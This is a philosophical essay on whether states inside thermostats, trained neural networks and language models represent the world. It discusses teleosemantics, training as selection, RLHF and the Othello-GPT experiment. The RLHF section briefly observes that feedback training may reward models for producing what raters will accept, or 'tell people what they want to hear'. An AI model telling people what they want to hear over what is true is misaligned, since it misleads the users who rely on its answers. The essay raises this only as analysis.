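Probably nobody would conclude that the rod's movement represents the trigger. Butlin suggests that a state with a producer and a consumer represents something if it also meets his condition, so the rod looks like a counterexample. He could reply that the flint, steel and powder form a single mechanism for firing, because the powder has no other use in the pistol. On this version, a hand switch might matter after all, because it would give the furnace a use that didn't involve the thermostat. The bend in the strip might then count as a representation even though the rod's movement didn't. The governor raises the same problem. Its linkage registers the arm angle, but whether the linkage is separate from the mechanism that drives the engine may depend on whether someone can also work the valve by hand.

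Butlin's reason for his condition suggests that a plain thermostat is at least closer to representing something than a pistol's spark is. A heating engineer can explain how a furnace makes heat without mentioning the thermostat, and then explain separately why the furnace runs on cold evenings. But the second explanation is very short, and we learn little more by adding that the closed contact represents the room as needing heat.

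The temperature estimate in the more elaborate thermostat explains more of the device's behavior. If a candle warms the strip in a cold room, the other two readings are still low, so the middle reading is low and the furnace runs. But if sunlight warms both the strip and the far wall, the estimate may be too high, and the air conditioner may start although the room is cold. The obvious explanation is that the device has overestimated the room's temperature, since neither the air conditioner nor the controller is broken. The same explanation would cover many other combinations of misleading readings.

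## AI systems whose functions are partly designed and partly learned

A thermostat with three sensors uses the median of their readings because an engineer designed it to. Engineers design only part of a neural network, which is made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by "weights", adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Engineers choose how many units there are and how they connect (the architecture), which examples to train on (the data) and how to score the network's output (the training objective). A training program then sets the weights, usually by starting with random ones and changing them a little at a time to improve the score.

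Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank that uses a neural network called SmartCredit to give loan applicants a credit score. The programmers trained it on millions of old cases by comparing its output with the scores human assessors had given. With different training examples, the same network could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation or favorite movies. A unit in the middle of the network produces the number 13,483. When an applicant named Lucie asks what this number means, the bank tells her that it doesn't mean anything by itself.

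Units in the middle of a network can come to vary reliably with some condition in the world. Training may then have given them the function of indicating that condition, even though no engineer assigned it to them.

### A unit that tracks whether anyone is home

Suppose a manufacturer replaces a thermostat's bimetallic strip with a small network. Every hour, the network receives the room's temperature and humidity, the light level and the house's electricity use. The engineers include the last three because cooking, sunshine and appliances all warm a house. The network's output, q, is the probability that the furnace will run during the next hour.

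The engineers train the network on records from trial houses, taken from cold hours when they had left the furnace off. The records show whether anyone pressed a button to complain. An hour of heating costs 1 point and a complaint costs 10, so the "loss" for each hour is

L = q + 10(1 − q)c

where c is 1 if somebody complained and 0 if nobody did. Suppose people were home for half of these hours and complained in half of the hours when they were home. A controller that always runs the furnace loses 1 point an hour, and one that never runs it loses 2.5. One that runs it only when somebody is home loses just half a point. So the network can do better if something in it distinguishes occupied houses from empty ones, although the formula doesn't mention occupancy.

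People at home breathe, cook, and turn on lights and appliances. After training, one of the network's units is very active when somebody is home and nearly inactive otherwise. Nobody planned this. The unit's activity, h, affects the output through a weight, w. If the output layer uses a common formula for turning its total into a probability, the training program changes w after each example by

Δw = η(10c − 1)q(1 − q)h

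where η is a small number that sets the size of the steps. After an hour with a complaint, 10c − 1 is 9, so the weight goes up. After an hour without one, it is −1, so the weight goes down slightly. Both changes are proportional to how active the unit was. A unit that was active mostly when people were home therefore gains influence over the furnace. The program adjusts the weights leading into the unit in a similar way, which makes the unit follow occupancy more closely.

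If a family goes on vacation and leaves lamps and a radio on timers to deter burglars, the unit becomes active and the furnace heats an empty house. The unit misrepresents the house as occupied if its function is to indicate that somebody is home. If it has no function, or only the function of indicating light and electricity use, it misrepresents nothing.

### Who gave the unit its function?

The engineers didn't know this unit would exist, so they can't have intended it to track occupancy, but they did intend the whole thermostat to keep people comfortable without wasting fuel. Perhaps the unit gets its function from that intention, much as a chameleon's new shade of brown gets its function from the mechanism that produced it. But the intention isn't about occupancy, so it can't by itself explain why the unit is about occupancy.

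Cappelen and Dever discuss a related question, which is what could make a state of SmartCredit count as classifying Lucie as high risk. Their argument has two premises. The first is that a state classifies something in this way because it has the function of giving rise to judgments that guide action. The second is that AI systems can have states with that function. To defend the second premise, someone has to say where the function comes from, and they list three possibilities:

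- the intentions of the system's designers
- whatever promotes the system's own "survival", in some sense that suits a machine
- the goals of the people and the AI system taken together

Cappelen and Dever don't endorse any of these options. For the trained thermostat, the second and third could both give the unit a function that no engineer had in mind. Training eliminated weights that wasted fuel on empty houses, and a household with this thermostat has lower bills because the unit tracks occupancy. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing whichever option would give interpreters the most knowledge. That may be a sensible way to choose a theory, but it doesn't establish that the unit had a function before anyone tried to interpret it.

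Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give a more direct argument that training supplies functions:

1. On teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on what an evolution-like process selected it to do.
2. Training tends to keep arrangements of weights that reduce the loss, as natural selection tends to keep traits that increase fitness.
3. The differences between the two processes don't matter to these theories.

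A trained network can therefore meet the teleosemantic condition for having representations. They think the most important difference between evolution and training is that mutations are random, while training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. They reply that both processes still create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

This reply doesn't address another difference between natural selection and gradient descent, the training method in the thermostat example. Natural selection works on a population in which some variants leave more offspring than others, while gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network. If having a function requires selection among variants, training one network this way doesn't give it a function.

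But learning also changes a single animal. In Fred Dretske's example, a state in a rat's brain comes to control lever-pressing because it indicated a light during training. The thermostat's unit similarly gained influence over the furnace because it was active in hours when people were home and could complain, and nobody had to notice this correlation. So even if gradient descent isn't selection, it resembles the kind of learning that Dretske thought could give a state a function. And if the manufacturer installs the same weights in a million thermostats because they worked well in trials, the copies also have a history of selection.

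Another objection is that the unit's function depends on a human decision, because engineers chose the objective and set the penalty for a complaint at 10 points. If they had set it at 1 point, leaving the furnace off in an occupied house would have lost only half a point an hour, and running it would have lost 1. The best controller would never have run the furnace, so tracking occupancy would have had no use. But the function in the rat's case also depended on a human decision, because an experimenter decided when food would appear.

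It also matters whether people's wishes determine when the unit is wrong. What counts as a mistake by Dennett's coin detector changes as soon as its owners want it to detect different coins. Suppose the thermostat's owners buy a piano and want the house warm even when they are out. The thermostat no longer does what they want, but its unit is still correct when it registers an empty house as empty. As with Dennett's survival robot, people can start a process without deciding what every resulting state is about.

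Training may still leave the content indeterminate. If guests who like the cold never complain, the unit may have the function of indicating that somebody who might complain is home. Cappelen and Dever raise a similar problem for a network that detects stop signs. The network responds to some complicated property that most of the training images with stop signs had and most of the others lacked. Small changes to a photograph, some invisible to people, can change the network's output. Calling the changed output a misclassification assumes that the network was supposed to detect stop signs rather than the property it responds to. The engineers intended the whole network to detect stop signs, but that intention doesn't settle what each unit inside it represents.

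### Functions that concern the world and functions that concern text

The thermostat's sensors respond to the house, but many language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receive only text. Engineers first train a model to predict the next "token" (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of writing. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the states of such a model can be about the world without anyone interpreting them. They think some can, mainly because of a second stage of training that uses human feedback.

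In this stage, engineers collect prompts that might lead to bad answers, such as requests for dangerous instructions or factual questions with one true answer. The model gives several answers to each prompt, and workers rank them by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness. The engineers train a second network, the "reward model", to predict these rankings. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

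The argument from human feedback has three premises:

1. A state can be about something in the world if it has suitable causal and informational connections to that thing, and a history that gives it a function whose success depends on how the world is.
2. Language models have such connections, because people who deal with the world wrote the text.
3. Training with human feedback rewards true answers and penalizes false ones, so it gives the model the function of producing true statements.

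So a model trained in this way can have states that are about the world, and it misrepresents the world when it produces a false statement. The model doesn't have to be accurate often for its states to have content, just as a beaver's tail splash can signal danger even if most splashes are false alarms.

In support of the second premise, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but can still think about it because they learned about it from others. A language model's connection to uranium also depends on other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this dependence explains how the model's states came to be about uranium, and doesn't mean that somebody has to interpret those states. In Horst's terms, the states' content is derived only in the causal sense.

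The third premise is harder to defend, because workers can reward only what they believe is true. If they are all wrong about which of two rivers is longer, training will reward the wrong answer. The model's function may then be to produce statements that the workers will accept. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves describe models as trained first to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear". A defender could reply that engineers use human feedback because workers usually prefer true answers to false ones. This would explain why truth matters to the function, but it relies on the engineers' purposes again.

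*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that later training on human feedback controls a model's output without significantly altering its internal representations, and that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities before this training was added. If so, human feedback doesn't explain why the inner states came to track things in the world. It could still give those states a new function, just as the food gave the state in the rat's brain control over the lever after that state already indicated the light.

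Coelho Mollo and Millière are less sure than Goldstein and Levinstein that training involves the relevant kind of selection. They say there is arguably such selection, at least as much as for other artifacts, because engineers choose among many designs. They add that learning may be enough to give a system functions, as it is on Shea's account.

Without human feedback, the case is weaker, because the model's immediate function is to predict tokens. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls this the problem of "text-boundedness". He describes a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which two people on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus listens in until it can predict their replies, then breaks the connection and answers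 one of them itself. It can use the signal for "coconut" in the right places, but it has never encountered a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't know what the messages mean, and that the same is true of models trained only on text.

One response is that the inner states of language models are arranged like things in the world. Williams discusses a study in which words for similar colors produced similar patterns of activity in several models. He replies that such correspondences are easy to find and don't amount to representation by themselves. This one could also be a by-product of how people use color words. To show that a model represents colors, researchers would have to show that it uses the correspondence and that this use explains its success at some task. Williams thinks even text-only models could meet this standard, but that researchers need to show that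 they do.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. A model that tracked some physics, for example, could better predict the next word in a physics textbook. The thermostat shows that training can produce a state that tracks something not specified in the objective. The text case is harder because the people whose presence the thermostat tracks are the ones who complain, whereas a language model's score depends on the world only through what people have written. If every history book gave the wrong date for a battle, a model would predict those books better by repeating the mistake. Training on prediction alone therefore rewards matching the text rather than the world wherever the two disagree, although they agree often enough for facts about the world to be useful.

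Training a network on photographs as well as text doesn't necessarily help it represent the world. CLIP is a network that engineers trained to match images with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gave it no function that depends on how the world is, because its score depended only on which image and caption belonged together. If somebody had captioned a photograph of a plywood horse "a horse", CLIP would have scored well by matching the two. They think a model that handles only text could have states about the world even though CLIP did not.

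### Changing an inner state

Even if training can give inner states functions, a particular state may do nothing. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four questions about a state in a brain or a computer: whether it carries information about something, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later processing could use, and whether later processing actually uses it. Carrying information is much like indication, so by itself it leaves no room for misrepresentation.

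Researchers often look for information in a network with a "probe", a separate program trained to identify some condition from the network's internal activity. A probe might be able to tell from the thermostat's network whether the television is on, even if that information doesn't affect the furnace. Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

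Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between two networks does not by itself establish what either represents. They hold that content depends partly on what later parts of a system do with a state. They are replying to researchers who have suggested that large networks are converging on the structure of reality, because networks with different training often organize examples in similar ways. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the reported similarity disappeared once they allowed for chance matches, which become more common as networks grow.

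A more informative test is to change the inner state and see what the network does. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on the game of Othello. Players take turns placing black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. The network received only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules, but it still learned to predict mostly legal moves.

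The researchers then trained probes to identify each square as black, white or blank from the network's inner activity, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Because the probes might have been computing the board from a record of the moves, the researchers edited the inner activity to correspond to a different board and let the network continue. Its predictions changed accordingly, and some of the moves it now predicted were illegal in the actual game. It even predicted suitable moves for boards that no legal game could produce. In another test, the researchers left out all the training games that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves, and the network did equally well on those games.

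The editing experiment shows that later parts of the network use the state that the probes found. This doesn't prove that the state has content, just as changing what the kidneys do with a drug that imitates vasopressin doesn't prove that vasopressin has content. But the idea that the network represents a board helps explain much more than the response to one signal, because it explains why particular changes to the inner activity lead to particular moves, even on boards that weren't in the training data.

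Goldstein and Levinstein admit that the rules of Othello are a kind of grammar, because they allow some sequences of moves and not others. The Othello experiment is therefore not decisive evidence that language models represent physical things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a game has its own world of pieces and positions, which isn't part of language. If so, the network's states could be about positions in the game even though its training involved no physical board.

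Later layers of a neural network seem to be consumers in Millikan's sense, because training adjusts them to respond usefully to earlier ones. This doesn't settle whether they meet Butlin's stricter condition, which requires separate mechanisms for registering a signal and producing behavior.

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) objects more generally to explaining representation by use. Wu argues that the main theories, including teleosemantics, can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything, because at some point they assume the system is already organized to use states as representations.

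The trained thermostat suggests a partial answer. Before training, the unit's activity may have a slight, accidental correlation with occupancy and a slight effect on the furnace. Training strengthens both, and no part of the network ever needs to treat the activity as a sign of something. But Wu also requires that the system's own organization, and not just an outside observer, detect when a state is wrong. The finished thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because nothing inside it detects the error when it heats an empty house. The program that calculated the loss during training did detect such errors, but the manufacturer doesn't install that program in homes. A thermostat that kept learning after installation would come closer to meeting the requirement.

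### What the text means

A chatbot's answers can have meaning even if nothing inside the model has content of its own. Suppose a programmer makes the thermostat's screen show "AWAY" whenever the occupancy unit is inactive. The word means what it does because of how English speakers use it. If the programmer had chosen "DRY" instead, the screen would often be wrong about the humidity, but the unit would track occupancy just as well.

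Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that philosophers should use theories of linguistic meaning to judge whether a language model uses words meaningfully. He thinks they have often asked instead whether the model has what it takes for mental states to have content, and concluded that its words are meaningless if it doesn't. On theories of linguistic meaning, a word's meaning depends on an existing language. A model's words depend on an existing language too, so they can be meaningful even if the model isn't a source of mental content.

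He supports this with two theories. One is Gareth Evans's account of names, on which a model can use a name meaningfully even though it can't help to sustain the practice of using that name in the way some people do. The other is Millikan's theory of language. On Freire and colleagues' summary of this part, words have functions, some of which they perform by corresponding to conditions in the world, and models produce words by using such correspondences. Freire and colleagues add that even if this is right, it doesn't justify ascribing mental properties to the models.

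Grindrod's argument therefore leaves open whether a model's inner states are about anything. A speaker's inner states can also be about something even if the sentences she produces are meaningless. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing any French. She has beliefs and desires, whether or not the sentences are meaningful when she says them.

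Some recent critics don't think language models have any content except what people give them. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, compares a language model's output to a thermometer that reads "22°C". If the reading is wrong, he says, the thermometer is malfunctioning but isn't mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. His argument assumes that content is original only if it is meaningful for the subject that has it. He adds that models produce text from statistical patterns, and that their training objective doesn't include meaning or truth. He concludes that any content they seem to have comes from people, and uses this to argue that they can't be morally responsible for what they do. Freire and colleagues conclude more cautiously that there is no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality.

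The thermometer is a reasonable comparison for output text, since people have to understand the words. It is less helpful for inner states, because nothing inside a thermometer uses its reading, whereas later parts of Othello-GPT use the board state. Keshet's requirement that content be meaningful for a subject would also exclude the internal magnets of bacteria and probably the early stages of human vision. People who think that content comes from functions have no reason to accept this requirement. Keshet's point about the training objective applies to predicting text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière would deny that it applies to training that rewards truthful answers.

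Keshet also relies on Searle's claim that following formal rules isn't enough for understanding. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) replies that a finite book couldn't list the answer to every multiplication problem, so it would have to contain a general method. Choi argues that the right arrangement of such methods is enough for meaning wherever there is a clear standard for correct answers. The multiplication example is a good reason not to dismiss the rulebook as a list of stored replies. But a pocket calculator also contains a general method, and someone can still say that its digits stand for numbers only because people read them that way. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality to other work.

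### Users, consciousness and the original/derived distinction

If representation always requires a user, some theories of consciousness have a problem. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, cite the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that a state represents something only if a downstream user relies on it for some practical purpose. They suggest that this could constrain theories that explain consciousness by representation without reference to users. An experience seems to belong to whoever has it, whether or not anything else uses it.

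One example is an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and otherwise outputs 0. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is then true when either input is. Which function it computes depends on how whatever uses its output interprets the voltages, not on anything in the gate itself.

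The user can be a device rather than a person. Suppose the gate is in a thermostat, with one input at 5 volts when the room is cold and the other at 5 volts when somebody is home. If the furnace starts when the gate puts out 5 volts, it runs only when both conditions hold, which is a good reason to say the gate computes AND. A theory of consciousness could therefore meet the constraint by requiring users inside the system. But it would have to explain why a furnace isn't the right kind of user, or accept that using a signal has little to do with consciousness.

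Other writers question whether the distinction between original and derived content is useful. In the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram proposes that something means what it has been optimized to reflect. Gradient descent optimized the language model, people optimized gradient descent, and evolution optimized people. On this view, as in Dennett's argument, human content is no less derived than the model's. Abram compares looking for something that raises human goals above a hammer's purpose to "chasing a ghost".

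Abram also considers a version that ignores history and counts something as optimized if assuming it was optimized predicts its features well. Swampman's thoughts could then have content from the start. But Abram accepts that "1+1=2" would also mean something if drifting gas particles formed it by chance.

Much like Horst, a commenter on the post distinguishes how content came about from whether it depends on interpretation. The engineers' plans helped bring about whatever content the thermostat's occupancy unit has, but that content need not depend on interpretation. Even if nobody ever discovers the unit, it will still become active when a family goes on vacation and leaves lamps on timers, and the furnace will heat an empty house. If that is an error, it isn't because anyone has interpreted the unit's activity as meaning that somebody is home.
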